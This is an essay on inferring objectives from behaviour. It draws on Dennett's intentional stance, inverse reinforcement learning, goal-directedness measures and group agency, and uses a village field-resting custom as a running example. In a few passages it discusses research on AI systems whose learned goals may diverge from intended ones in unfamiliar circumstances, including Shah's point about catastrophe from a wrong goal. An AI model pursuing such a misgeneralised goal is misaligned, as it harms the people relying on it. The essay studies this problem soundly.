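It is unclear how far these experiments apply to traditional technology. Participants in Gothenburg chose their settings on a computer, and some were surprised to discover a real wheel in front of them. By contrast, a hunter who makes his own bow handles the wood for years, sees how each arrow flies and eats what he shoots. The experiments could therefore underestimate what toolmakers know, but they could also overestimate it, because nearly all the participants in Gothenburg were university students who had learned some physics at school.

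Other researchers have found more understanding in people who make things by hand. *Cognitive requirements of cumulative culture* (2015) describes a basket-making experiment and argues that people needed to reason about cause and effect to plan their first basket and then improve it. Jacob Harris, Robert Boyd and Brian Wood asked Hadza men, who hunt with bows in northern Tanzania, how the parts of a bow affect the way it shoots. According to their paper *The role of causal knowledge in the evolution of traditional technology* (2021), the men understood much of the mechanics but not all. Boyd had also worked on the original wheel experiment.

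Partial understanding is probably common, and it makes the purpose of a tool easier to identify. A man who knows that a stiffer bow shoots harder can choose stiff wood for that reason, even if he shapes the tips as his father did without knowing why. He wants his arrows to hit hard and fly straight, and he can tell us so. The shape of the tips contributes to that objective, though it may have a selected function that he can't name.

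Understanding matters most when circumstances change. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* argues that someone who copies a technique without knowing why it works may do well until the usual materials run out or the tool has to do a different job. A bowmaker who understands stiffness can test unfamiliar wood by bending it, while one who knows only that his people use a certain tree has to guess. He can still see whether the new bow shoots well and try again. The women of Yasawa would have a harder time if new fish arrived on their reef, because a mother who ate the wrong one might never find out that it had harmed her child.

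## Attributing goals because they predict behaviour

The women of Yasawa can't explain how their taboos protect a baby, but an observer could still try to predict what they would do if the fish on their reef changed. The observer would suppose the women are pursuing some goal, work out what would serve it in the new situation, and check whether they do that. The philosopher Daniel Dennett described this method in *Intentional Systems* (1971), with the example of a chess-playing computer.

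The computer's opponent can try to predict its next move in three ways. From the *physical stance*, he starts with the physical state of the machine and applies the laws of nature. This would be hopeless for predicting chess moves, but it is how he knows that a flooded computer won't work. From the *design stance*, he assumes that each part works as designed, and he traces the program step by step. Dennett thought that by 1971 the best programs were too complex for even their designers to predict this way. The opponent can instead take the *intentional stance*. He assumes that the computer wants to win and knows where the pieces are, so he expects it to make the best move available. The same person might take the intentional stance to play against the machine, the design stance to improve it and the physical stance to repair it.

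*True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) sets out the intentional stance as a procedure. We decide to treat something as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predict that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. People do this so easily that they rarely notice how much it lets them predict. Suppose we overhear Mrs Gardner on the telephone with her husband, who is bringing his boss home within the hour, and she tells him to pick up some wine. We can predict that a car will soon stop outside and two people will get out, one carrying a bottle. Somebody who knew all of physics but nothing about beliefs and desires would have to calculate the car's whole journey, including every collision the driver avoids, to make the same prediction.

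### Predictions that come too cheaply

Almost any behaviour fits some goal. Dennett imagined a lectern that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. From this we would correctly predict that it will stay put. But Dennett did not count the lectern as a genuine believer, because we already knew what it would do and chose its beliefs and desires to match.

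Goals that people attribute to institutions can have the same defect. If a village has held a ceremony every year for three centuries, we already expect it to continue, and saying that the village wants to continue it adds no new prediction. If a whole village can have goals at all, solidarity is a more useful candidate, because it predicts that the ceremony will shrink once a weekly market brings the families together.

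An observer can also protect a favoured goal from failed predictions. As Dennett noted, when people don't act as we expect, we first revise what we think they know or how much they want each thing, and only then doubt that they are rational. This is sensible with a friend who misses a meeting, since she may not have heard that the time had changed. But if the ceremony doesn't shrink, an observer can always say that the villagers haven't noticed the market's effect. That excuse is useful only if it leads to another prediction that could fail, such as that the ceremony will shrink once somebody points the effect out to them.

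Dennett applied the stance even to a thermostat, which turns off the boiler when it "believes" that the room is warm enough. Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, suggested a stricter condition, that attributing a goal should unify behaviour that no single mechanism explains. An animal seeks food through many different movements, in response to many different sensations, and a physiologist is unlikely to find anything that these movements share and its other movements lack. We unify them by saying that the animal is looking for food. A thermostat fails the condition because one simple mechanism explains everything it does.

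Dennett also thought that a simple thermostat hardly has beliefs about heat, since the same device could control the water in a tank or the speed of a train. He imagined extending it so that it could see people shivering, work out that Winnipeg is cold in December, and buy fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer. As the device gains more ways to learn about the temperature and change it, it becomes harder to use for anything else, and we have better reasons for saying that its states are about heat.

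In 1971 Dennett claimed only that the intentional stance works. *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011) quotes his early view that we can settle whether something is an intentional system without asking whether it really has beliefs. Ten years later he held that to have beliefs and desires is just to be reliably predictable from the intentional stance. He denied that this makes goals a matter of opinion, because although we can choose whether to adopt the stance, whether its predictions succeed is an objective fact. He imagined Martians who could predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers and vocal cords as he orders 500 shares of General Motors. If they didn't see that countless other movements, or a different broker, would have had the same effect on the market, they would have missed what Dennett calls "a real pattern".

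However, a pattern in past behaviour may not continue. Rohin Shah made this point in a comment on jbkjr's blog post *Grokking the Intentional Stance* (2021), while discussing arguments that an AI system might cause a catastrophe because it has the wrong goal. If having a goal only means that the goal predicts the system's behaviour, then successful predictions in familiar circumstances give no reason to expect success in circumstances unlike any we have observed. jbkjr replied that we can require a goal to predict behaviour in new circumstances too, but agreed that we need further assumptions about how the system works inside before we can expect the goal to do so. The same problem arises with a village that has never had a market.

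### Reasons that nobody has in mind

Dennett expected the intentional stance to work on living things because natural selection favours creatures that usually do what suits their needs. Explorers on a distant planet could make useful predictions about its inhabitants by identifying the local dangers and food sources and assuming that the inhabitants want to survive and reproduce. They might still be wrong about what a species like Pietroski's kimu wants, since kimu avoid predators only because they like looking at something red.

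A creature also need not be aware of the reasons for its behaviour. A newly hatched cuckoo looks for other eggs in the nest and tries to roll them over the edge. This benefits the cuckoo because the other chicks would compete with it for its foster parents' attention. The cuckoo surely doesn't know this, and natural selection doesn't think. Dennett calls such a reason, which nobody represents, a *free-floating rationale*.

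Dennett thinks researchers have to investigate how far the rationale is also the chick's own. For example, a researcher could put a pebble in the nest. If the chick pushed that out too, it would probably be responding to the feel of a hard object, much as the frog responds to small dark moving things.

Many practices seem to have free-floating rationales. Long before anybody knew about enzymes, there was a good reason to leave manioc pulp for two days. But, as with a selected function, this reason explains the practice only if the benefit kept it going.

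### Searle's objection

The American philosopher John Searle thinks that attributing goals because they predict behaviour confuses having a goal with behaving *as if* one had a goal. His *Consciousness, explanatory inversion, and cognitive science* (online 2011) argues that unconscious mental states must in principle be accessible to consciousness. A woman who isn't thinking about her childhood home still has a memory of it, because she could bring it to mind. If she could never become aware of a brain state, Searle would deny that it is about anything.

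Searle thinks that words get their meaning from the more basic intentionality of the people who use them, according to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Nanay (2006) describes a parallel argument that computers' states have only the meaning their programmers gave them. On this view, the chess computer doesn't want to win, and a free-floating rationale isn't a reason for anything, since nobody could ever become aware of it.

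According to Dennett (1993), in *Review of Searle, The Rediscovery of the Mind*, Searle extends the objection to biology, holding that a heart has effects but no functions, apart from the effects that people happen to value. Dennett imagines one biologist who says that eagles' wings are adaptations for flying and another who says that they are racks for displaying feathers. He argues that Searle would have to say neither is closer to the truth. That does not follow, because Searle could agree that flying, not display, explains why eagles have wings, and object only to calling flight their function.

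Dennett's spider example is a bigger problem for Searle. Suppose neurophysiologists find a state of the spider's nervous system that represents where a fly is in the web, and two others that represent the best and second-best routes to it. On Searle's view, these states really represent the fly and the routes only if the spider is conscious, and he admits he doesn't know whether fleas or crabs are conscious. So the scientists might be able to predict everything the spider does without knowing whether they can say it is trying to reach the fly.

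Dennett also challenges the contrast between borrowed goals and our own. He imagines somebody who wants to sleep until the year 2401 and builds a robot to protect their sleeping capsule. Since nobody will be awake to guide it, the robot must find energy, avoid danger and make its own plans, some of which might harm the sleeper. Dennett argues that if the robot's goals are still only borrowed, then so are ours, because natural selection shaped us to preserve genes, which have no minds. Searle could answer that nobody designed us, so there was no mind to borrow our goals from.

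Kriegel thinks philosophers should take more seriously the idea that intentionality depends on consciousness. Much of the disagreement disappears, though, if we distinguish intentions from objectives. It is reasonable to count something as a person's intention only if they could become aware of it. But we can find out whether a spider has an objective without knowing whether it is conscious, by blocking its best route and seeing whether it takes the second-best.

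### What grooming is for

Hanson and Simler use the same kind of reasoning to argue for hidden motives. One of their examples is grooming among nonhuman primates, which comb dirt and parasites out of each other's fur. Hygiene, the apparent purpose, doesn't fully explain this behaviour.

| Observation | What we would expect if grooming were only for hygiene |
|---|---|
| Primates spend more time grooming than they need to | They would stop when the fur was clean |
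| They mostly groom others | They would mostly clean themselves, at least where they can reach |
| The time a species spends grooming is unrelated to how much hair it has | Hairier species would groom for longer |
| The time is related to the size of its social groups | Group size would make no difference |

Hanson and Simler argue that grooming also helps primates form alliances. A primate that spends an hour on another's fur can't use that hour for something else, so grooming is a credible signal of trust. This would explain why primates groom for longer than cleaning requires and why they mostly groom others. It would also explain the connection with group size, because animals in larger groups have more relationships to maintain. Hanson and Simler accept that grooming removes parasites, but they think this is only part of its purpose.

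Hygiene can explain some of these observations with extra assumptions. Animals might take turns because they can't easily reach their own backs, and parasites may spread faster in larger groups. The lack of any relation to hair is harder to explain this way, so the four observations together are much stronger evidence than any one of them.

Comparisons between species are mainly evidence about function. They can suggest what selection favoured, but an individual monkey may groom others just because it enjoys grooming. To show that the monkey itself is seeking allies, researchers would have to see it respond to changes in who could help it. For example, it might stop grooming a partner who had lost a fight and start grooming the winner, even though both had equally dirty fur.

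### Davis's argument for algorithmic intent

The blogger Zack Davis turned Hanson's approach into a general argument about intent. It has three premises:

1. If somebody's actions systematically lead to results that rank high by some recognisable standard, this is not a coincidence. Something causes it.
2. Whatever else intent may be, it is the cause of such optimised behaviour.
3. This cause can operate without anybody being aware of it.

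Davis concludes that we can often infer intent from what behaviour achieves, and he calls intent in this wider sense *algorithmic intent*. He compares widening the term to learning that ice is a form of water. The word "water" then covers more than the liquid, which causes no trouble as long as people make clear which sense they mean.

Davis illustrates the idea by contrasting two kinds of error. Someone who adds 143 and 28 and gets 161 has forgotten to carry the one. If we point this out, he will say "oops" and correct it, because he had no reason to want the wrong answer. He may make more mistakes when he is tired, but we can't use his wishes to predict which ones. In the other case, a father is trying to talk calmly with his teenage son but sometimes loses control and makes angry threats, and this tends to happen just when calm talk isn't getting him what he wants. Davis doesn't regard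 these outbursts as random mistakes, because they serve a purpose and resist correction.

The contrast is useful, but frustration alone might produce the same timing. We would learn more by checking whether the outbursts depend on their results. If threats stopped working on the son and the father gradually gave them up, or if he never lost control in front of people who would hold it against him, it would be harder to believe that he couldn't help it.

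A single convenient error is much weaker evidence of a goal. Davis describes baking with somebody who asks why he added an eighth of a cup of vanilla. He mishears this as a question about whether he added it, answers "yes", and so avoids revealing that he doesn't know what he is doing. He finds this suspiciously convenient, but people mishear welcome questions too, so we would need to know whether he mishears unwelcome ones more often.

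Errors can also come to serve a purpose after people have made them. Suppose a shopkeeper makes 100 random mistakes in adding up bills, half of them in his favour. He rechecks a bill only when the total looks too low, and so catches 40 of the 50 mistakes that would cost him money. Of the 60 that remain, 50 are in his favour. Davis is right that this isn't a coincidence, but it results from how the shopkeeper checks his bills, not from how he adds them up.

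### Lookup tables and pale skin

A thought experiment about a giant lookup table shows how far the cause of optimised behaviour can be from the behaviour itself. The table lists the response a conscious mind would give to every possible input, so it would pass any test of its behaviour without doing any reasoning.

Davis replies that such a table would never arise by chance. Twenty yes-or-no observations can combine in about a million ways, and three hundred in more ways than there are atoms in the observable universe. Something would have had to work out a sensible response to each combination. This supports Davis's claim that optimised behaviour needs a cause, but the cause would be whatever compiled the table, and we could infer that this cause had aims without inferring that the table has any.

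The taboos on Yasawa resemble a lookup table, with an entry for each kind of fish. If generations of copying selected the entries that protected babies, that explains why the taboos protect them so well. It doesn't show that a woman who follows the taboos is working out which fish are dangerous.

One commenter objected that Davis's definition covers far too much. Pale skin helps people make vitamin D in weak sunlight, and this is no coincidence, so the definition seems to imply that a pale man intends to make vitamin D even if he has never heard of it. The commenter also imagined that the atmosphere changed and the man's distant descendants evolved a different skin colour. Surely this wouldn't show what the man himself intended.

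Another commenter replied with Dennett's intentional stance, arguing that we should attribute algorithmic intent only when supposing a goal lets us describe behaviour much more briefly than the physical or design stance would. A goal doesn't shorten the description of skin, because we can describe its behaviour just as well by how it makes pigment. By Bennett's condition, too, we shouldn't attribute a goal even to skin that tans, since a single mechanism accounts for all its changes.

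This reply deals with pale skin, but it requires changing Davis's premise that intent causes optimised behaviour, since natural selection, a designer or a habit of checking can also cause it. Davis partly anticipates this by suggesting that we call something an optimisation process if we can predict its effects more easily by attributing goals to it than by simulating it in detail. We would then have to show that attributing a goal helps us predict what the man or his skin will do, not just that the result is useful.

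Davis's claim that intent doesn't require awareness is easier to defend for people than for other things. He retells the story of a player who found a loophole in an online game and told teammates not to mention it to the administrators. When the administrators later accused the player of cheating, the player was outraged, and only afterwards remembered telling the others to keep quiet. People can evidently act on a motive without being aware of it at the time. But this player eventually recognised the motive, so even Searle could accept it as real.

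Davis also wants to say that a *Photuris* firefly deceives its prey when it imitates another species' mating signal. Searle would accept this only if the firefly could become aware of what it was doing. Dennett could say that there is a good reason for the signal, but the reason may not be the firefly's own.

### Intent and blame

In ordinary speech, saying that somebody intended harm usually means blaming them for it. The commenter who raised the example of skin worried that readers would miss the new definition and understand "intent" in the usual sense. Another pointed out that discussions of intent are mostly about people, so a definition that makes it clearer what we mean when we talk about fireflies, but less clear when we talk about people, may not be an improvement.

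Davis wants some of the blame for deliberate deception to apply even when nobody meant to deceive. He imagines a company that advertises a product as a disinfectant for wolf bites when it causes cancer. Its lawyer argues that nobody meant to deceive, because the company only generated many advertisements with a language model and kept the one that sold best. Davis hopes that a court would reject this defence. Like the shopkeeper, the company didn't need to write a lie on purpose, because it chose whichever advertisement sold best. But a court could also blame the company for failing to check whether its advertisement was true, without deciding whether anything intended to deceive.

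Davis concedes that letting people attribute unconscious motives to each other, as he proposes, will lead to bitter accusations that are hard to refute. If somebody accused of lying replies that he believes what he said, his accuser can still call him an "algorithmic liar". Davis thinks this worry is plausible but says that, as someone trying to think accurately, he may consider only which descriptions summarise his observations most briefly. A commenter rejected this rule and added that Davis had not shown that his use of "intent" shortens descriptions.

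Such accusations are hard to refute, which matters even to somebody who cares only about accuracy. If a sincere denial isn't evidence against the accusation, the accuser should say what would be. A customer could show the shopkeeper that most of his mistakes are in his own favour. If he then starts checking every bill, he probably never wanted to overcharge anyone. If he goes on checking only the low ones, he now knows what his habit does, and we can accuse him of intent in the ordinary sense.

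## How far behaviour determines an objective

Until somebody tells the shopkeeper about his mistakes, his behaviour fits at least two objectives. He may want to overcharge his customers, or only to avoid losing money. This is a case of *underdetermination*, in which the same behaviour fits several objectives equally well. Computer scientists have studied the problem mathematically because they hope machines can learn what people want by observing what people do.

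### Inferring a reward from choices

In reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a *reward function*, which gives each situation a score, and a machine learns to act so as to earn the most reward over time. In *inverse reinforcement learning*, a researcher starts with the behaviour and tries to work out which reward function it maximises. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out methods for doing this in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), and found that many reward functions fit the same behaviour, even if the observer knows what the agent would do in every situation and assumes it always makes the best choice.

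Their condition for a reward function *R* to fit is that, for every action *a*,

> (P<sub>π</sub> − P<sub>a</sub>)(I − γP<sub>π</sub>)<sup>−1</sup> *R* ≥ 0

P<sub>π</sub> contains the probabilities of moving from each situation to each other one if the agent behaves as usual, and P<sub>a</sub> contains those probabilities if it takes action *a*. I is the identity matrix, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The condition means that the agent could never gain by doing something different once and then returning to its usual behaviour. If every reward is zero, the left side is also zero and the condition holds whatever the agent does, so we can never rule out that the agent is indifferent to everything.

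Some of the ambiguity is harmless because different rewards can express the same preferences on different scales. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that an agent with rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four situations would make the same choices everywhere as one with rewards of 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1.

Other ambiguities matter, but an experimenter can remove them. In Amin and Singh's example, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest route to square X, and passes through square Y when doing so adds no steps. It may care only about X, or it may also like Y a little. The experimenter rebuilds the walls so that X is at least eleven steps away and Y at most four. The agent now goes to Y, so it must value Y. Rebuilding the walls is a *separating test*, a change of circumstances after which the agent's best act depends on which of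 two candidate objectives it has.

Amin and Singh prove that an experimenter who could rearrange an agent's surroundings at will would need few experiments, even in a large world, because she could test many situations at once. She first offers the agent choices between pairs of situations until she finds its favourite and least favourite. For each remaining situation, she then offers a choice between getting it for certain and a gamble between the favourite and the least favourite, and adjusts the odds until the agent is indifferent. But observing the agent in a single maze may reveal little. In simulations where one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing, the best method that used a single maze misjudged some square by more than 5.

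Nobody can rebuild a village's surroundings like this, but floods, new markets and new roads sometimes change them. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) likewise cites earlier work in which combining behaviour from several tasks reduced ambiguity about the objective.

### When people make mistakes

Amin and Singh's proof assumes that the agent always chooses what is best for it, but people don't always do so. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, therefore try to infer both a reward function and a *planner* from behaviour. The planner is the way a person gets from what they want to what they do, including all their biases and mistakes.

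Suppose Anna eats chocolate after every dinner. She may love chocolate and always choose what she likes best, hate it and always choose what she likes least, or not care what she eats and simply follow a routine. More generally, let *R* be a reward of 1 for doing whatever Anna does and 0 for doing anything else. Her behaviour fits a perfectly rational planner with reward *R*, a perfectly anti-rational planner with reward −*R*, and an indifferent planner with no reward. Watching more dinners wouldn't show which is right, because all three pairs of planner and reward predict the same acts in every situation.

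Armstrong and Mindermann argue that simplicity does not favour the right explanation, though most of us would rely on it to dismiss the last two stories. They measure a description's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. For any of the three pairs, the program needs little more than a record of Anna's behaviour. A realistic account of Anna needs a much longer program, because it has to specify which of her choices are mistakes and how bad they are. For example, experimenters have found that irrelevant numbers, such as the last digits of their social security numbers, can change how much people will pay for goods. A realistic account would have to explain why this bias seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

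We can also take any account of what Anna wants and how she chooses, even the most realistic one, reverse both parts, and get exactly the same behaviour. Reversing them barely lengthens the program, so we can't use simplicity to distinguish what Anna wants from its opposite.

Armstrong and Mindermann do not prove that realistic accounts are more complex, and simplicity depends partly on the programming language. The argument about mirror images is more secure because it requires only a language in which a minus sign is easy to write. If a machine tried to help Anna while knowing nothing about her planner, then whatever it did, some reward function that fits her behaviour would make its choice at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake.

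Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that anyone who infers wants from behaviour needs *normative assumptions* about which wants are plausible and what behaviour is roughly sensible. People seem to share many of these assumptions, since they often agree about when somebody is irrational. Economists who infer preferences from purchases, for example, assume that buyers choose rationally. Armstrong and Mindermann warn against assuming too much rationality, because people who fail at something achievable did not necessarily want to fail. Critics of Beer's slogan made the same objection.

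The mirror image matters less if we only want to know what Anna steers towards. If Anna hated chocolate but always chose what she hated, she would still go to another shop when the first had sold out. Getting chocolate would be her objective, though not what she wanted. Natural selection wouldn't favour one Anna over the other, because they behave identically. But we would still have to decide what counts as a mistake. If Anna skips chocolate one night in ten, she may have forgotten it, or she may want chocolate only on nights when she isn't full.

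### Scoring a goal by its predictions

A clumsy mouse may still want cheese, so a test for goals should not require perfect choices. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned Dennett's intentional stance into a score that allows for any level of skill. They call it *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, or MEG:

> MEG = max<sub>*q*</sub> E[ Σ ( log *q*(*d* | *s*) − log 1/*n* ) ]

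Here *d* is what the agent does at each decision, *s* is what it observes beforehand and *n* is the number of options. E is the average over the agent's actual behaviour. Each *q* is a model of an agent that achieves the goal to a certain degree and is otherwise as random as possible. The first logarithm measures how well this model predicts the real agent, and the second measures how well random guessing would do. The score is the best model's improvement over guessing.

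For a single decision, the model agent chooses each option with a probability proportional to e<sup>β*u*</sup>, where *u* is how well the option serves the goal on average. If β is zero, it chooses at random, and as β grows, it chooses the best option more reliably. Suppose a mouse can go left or right and goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best-fitting model also gives that choice a probability of 80%, and the mouse scores 0.28 bits (0.19 in natural logarithms). A mouse that always went towards the cheese would score one bit, the maximum for a choice between two options.

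The score is zero for any goal that the agent can't affect. If ceremonies have no influence on rain, Hopi dancers score zero for seeking rain, however much they want it. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) proposes judging an agent's behaviour relative to its beliefs as well as the facts. This would work better for the dancers, but an observer would first have to find out what they believe.

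### Why the village rests its field

Suppose that a village's custom is to leave a field unplanted every fourth year, and that it does so in 90 of the 100 years when a rest is due. An agronomist thinks that the villagers are trying to restore the soil. The villagers say that the fourth year belongs to a god, whom they honour by leaving the field idle. Both objectives recommend resting. Whichever one we test, the best model rests the field 90% of the time, and the score per decision is

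> 1 − H(0.9) = 0.9 log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log₂(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.53 bits

H(0.9), about 0.47 bits, is the *entropy* of the choice, meaning our uncertainty about it when we know only that it goes one way nine times out of ten. Observing a thousand more years of the same kind would make us more certain of both scores, but they would still be equal.

In another 100 years when a rest is due, a flood has just covered the field with rich silt. Somebody who rested the field only to restore the soil would plant it in these years, because the soil doesn't need a rest and resting it would mean losing a harvest. The god still claims the year, so somebody resting the field for him would leave it unplanted. The villagers again rest the field in 90 of the 100 years.

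Suppose the stakes are equal, so that an unnecessary rest is as bad for the soil objective as a necessary rest is good. If the model agent for this objective rests the field with probability *r* in ordinary years, it must do so with probability 1 − *r* after a flood. Its pooled score per decision is

> 1 + ½ log₂ *r* + ½ log₂(1 − *r*)

The score for "restore the soil" is highest when *r* is one half, where it equals zero, the same as a coin toss. Predicting rest more often in ordinary years improves the predictions for those years but worsens them for flood years, so no level of skill makes "restore the soil" a better predictor than a coin. The score for honouring the god remains 0.53, because he wants the field rested in all 200 years.

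The result depends on how much harm an unnecessary rest does compared with the benefit of a necessary one. If the harm were only a tenth of the benefit, the villagers would have little reason to handle the flood years correctly, and the soil objective would still score about 0.2 bits. An investigator would therefore need to know how much the village loses by giving up a harvest.

Restoring the soil could still be the custom's selected function even if the score is zero. Suppose that in the past floods came in only one due year out of ten. Resting eventually gained a household one sack of grain in an ordinary due year and lost it one sack after a flood. Over ten due years, households that always rested their fields gained eight sacks more than households that never did. If people copied their more prosperous neighbours, the custom spread because it restored the soil. A household that rested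 its fields except after floods would have done even better, but others could not copy this if nobody tried it. In that case the villagers would not be pursuing good soil, just as the kimu were not pursuing safety.

The villagers' score for honouring the god doesn't show that they are pious. Villagers who wanted to follow the calendar or avoid a quarrel with the priest would also rest the field in all 200 years, and both objectives score 0.53. So does the empty objective of leaving the field idle. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that any perfectly regular behaviour gets the maximum score if an agent's own actions can count as its goal. They avoid this by measuring goals in terms of other things, such as where the mouse ends up, but someone has to choose those things.

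If an observer saw only the flood years, the soil objective would score 0.53, even though resting is reliably the wrong choice for the soil in those years. This is because the measure scores a system as highly for reliably defeating a goal as for reliably achieving it. MacDermott and colleagues reason that neither is likely to be an accident. They suggest that anyone who dislikes this can make the score negative when the agent does worse than chance.

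### Every system fits some description

The empty objective is one case of a more general problem. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) ask which systems an observer can describe in terms of goals and beliefs. They assume the observer knows how the system would respond to any series of inputs. The observer then imagines a world the system might believe it lives in, which need not resemble the real one, and decides what would count as success there. The description is acceptable if the system's behaviour maximises its chance of succeeding at least once in that world.

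McGregor and colleagues prove that every system has an acceptable description, though it may be trivial. For example, any system can be described as believing that its actions make no difference to its success. If that belief were true, all behaviour would be equally good, so whatever the system did would be the best it could do. Being able to describe a village as pursuing a goal is therefore no evidence that it has one.

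We might instead ask for a description under which the system's actual behaviour is the *only* best behaviour. McGregor and colleagues show that this is possible exactly when the behaviour is deterministic, meaning that the same history always leads to the same act. If a system chooses between two acts by chance, and this is the best it can do, then it would do equally well by always choosing one of them. (There are exceptions for agents with limited memory, who can sometimes do best by choosing at random.)

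If the village's ten exceptions in each set of due years happen by chance, no description makes its behaviour the only best behaviour. But if the villagers plant in a due year exactly when the granary is nearly empty, their behaviour is deterministic once the observer counts the state of the granary among the things they respond to. An investigator should therefore look for what the exceptional years had in common before calling them mistakes.

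Even when a description picks out a single behaviour, many other descriptions may pick out the same one. We can always say that a deterministic system believes it must act exactly as it does or lose all hope of success, but this is no more informative than the wishes Dennett attributed to his lectern. McGregor and colleagues show that if such a description fits a system now, an updated version will fit after the system learns something new, unless the system has certain limits on its memory. They don't yet have a method for deciding which descriptions are better, though they suspect that the limits of real agents will help to provide one.

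### Finer goals and other agents

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They think a score shows only how well a particular model fits a system. One of their reasons is that we can always make a goal more specific by adding another condition. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece or any piece, and it may want to eat the cheese now or keep it for later.

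An experiment by MacDermott and colleagues illustrates the difficulty. They simulated an agent on a small grid and gradually enlarged the area that counted as its goal. The agent's score for that goal fell as the area grew, because reaching an easier target is weaker evidence of trying to reach it. But the agent always headed for the nearest part of the area, so it kept a high score for the narrower goal of reaching just those squares. The narrower goal therefore scored higher than the wide one, even though the wide goal had produced the behaviour.

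No number of tests can exclude every finer goal, but we usually need only the distinctions that would change our predictions. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a machine that only needs to find the best way to act can use any reward function that has the same best behaviour as the true one. A grain merchant who wants to know whether the village will plant after the next flood needs to know whether the villagers are acting for the soil or for the god. He doesn't need to know whether they are honouring the god or his wife, if both claim the same year.

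Rajcic and Søgaard's objection about interacting agents is harder to answer. They imagine two mice that can smell the same cheese and watch each other move. If the first mouse walks away from the cheese, it may be bluffing or it may have a poor sense of smell. The second mouse can't choose well without working out which, and that may depend on what the first mouse expects it to think. Single-agent models leave out this reasoning. Game-theoretic models include it, but the calculation they require grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

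Suppose each household in a village rests its field mainly because its neighbours would object if it didn't. A model of one household would treat these objections as fixed. But if a flood led several households to plant at once, they could hardly object to each other's planting, and the rest might follow. We could know exactly how every household behaves in ordinary years and still fail to predict this.

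Rajcic and Søgaard accept that a goal we can't measure may still exist, and that measuring goals can be useful if researchers are open about their assumptions. They are right that the observer chooses which goals to test and which facts to include, but the observer doesn't choose the result. An agronomist who was certain that the villagers cared about the soil and agreed about the stakes would also have got zero. Rajcic and Søgaard would prefer to study how agents behave in realistic simulations under varying constraints. This is close to running separating tests, although they want to study the behaviour without first deciding on a goal.

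### Finding tests that separate the candidates

An investigator can start by listing the objectives that seem worth considering, then look for circumstances in which they recommend different acts.

| Circumstances | Restore the soil | Honour the god | Follow the calendar | Avoid the neighbours' disapproval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A flood enriches the soil in a due year | Plant | Rest | Rest | Rest |
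| The soil is exhausted a year early | Rest | Plant | Plant | Plant |
| The priest announces that the god wants a crop this time | Rest | Plant | Rest | Do what the neighbours expect |
| A household has a hidden field that is due for a rest | Rest | Rest | Rest | Plant |

The tests together separate all four objectives, though no single test does. A few observations may be enough if the objectives lead to very different behaviour. Suppose that after a flood, people who cared about the soil would rest the field 10% of the time, and people who honoured the god would rest it 90% of the time. Each rest multiplies the odds that they are honouring the god rather than caring for the soil by nine, so three rests multiply them by 729.

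However, this calculation assumes that the villagers' mistakes are independent. If they don't know that silt enriches the soil, they will rest the field after every flood even if they care only about restoring the soil. The same ignorance would explain all three rests and the score of zero. An observer can't infer an objective from a test without assuming something about what people believe.

In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) show that this problem remains even when we know an agent's objective exactly. They imagine a medical AI system that chooses between two treatments to give patients the best chance of a good outcome. Among the patients it has learned from, 60% do well on treatment A and 40% on treatment B, so it prefers A. It must then treat patients who also take a drug that corrects their blood pressure. Bellot and colleagues construct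 two models of the disease that make the same predictions for every earlier patient. In one, 80% of the new patients would do well on A and 20% on B. In the other, 40% would do well on A and 80% on B. Nobody can tell from the system's earlier choices which model it has learned, so nobody can predict which treatment it will choose for the new patients.

Behaviour can still rule out some acts. Bellot and colleagues derive a formula for when an observer can be sure that the agent will not choose a certain option. The observer is more likely to be sure if the new circumstances were already common where they watched the agent. A flood that comes every few years is therefore a better test of the villagers' objectives than a disaster none of them has seen, because we have a better idea of what they expect to happen.

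The agronomist could also change what the villagers believe by planting a silted field in a due year and showing them the crop. If they still rested their own fields after the next flood, ignorance would no longer explain it. If they planted, that would be some evidence that they had wanted good soil all along, although a large harvest might also tempt people who had been honouring the god.

She can check some of her other assumptions by asking the farmers what they think silt does and how much a lost harvest would hurt. (Researchers studying an AI model can also look for evidence in its internal states.) But she can't use the farmers' answers to rule out that they are perfectly anti-rational, because answering is also behaviour, and the farmers would give the same answers under Armstrong and Mindermann's mirror image.

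## When a group counts as the owner of an objective

The agronomist scored the village as a single agent that rested its field in 90 years out of 100. But perhaps each household honours the god for its own reasons, and "the village honours the god" is only shorthand for what the households do. In that case, the members would own the objective. The village itself would own it only if it were organised to act on an aim that its members need not share. Philosophers call such a group a *group agent*.

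In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit start from what any agent needs. According to *A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency* (2016), they set three conditions:

1. It has representations, such as beliefs, of how things are.
2. It has motivations, such as desires or preferences, about how things should be.
3. It can process these representations and motivations and act on them.

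List and Pettit think that companies, trade unions, governments, churches and universities can meet all three conditions. The conditions concern what a state such as a belief does, not what it consists of, so a company's belief that sales are falling might be a line in a board-approved forecast, provided that the staff treat the line as settled and cut production because of it. A crowd that runs for shelter when it starts to rain doesn't meet the conditions, because each person acts on their own belief and their own wish to stay dry.

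### A court that disagrees with its judges

List and Pettit's main argument against the view that a company's beliefs are just the beliefs of most of its directors comes from a puzzle about voting. Suppose three judges must decide whether a defendant owes money for breaking a contract. By law, he must pay if and only if there was a valid contract and he broke it.

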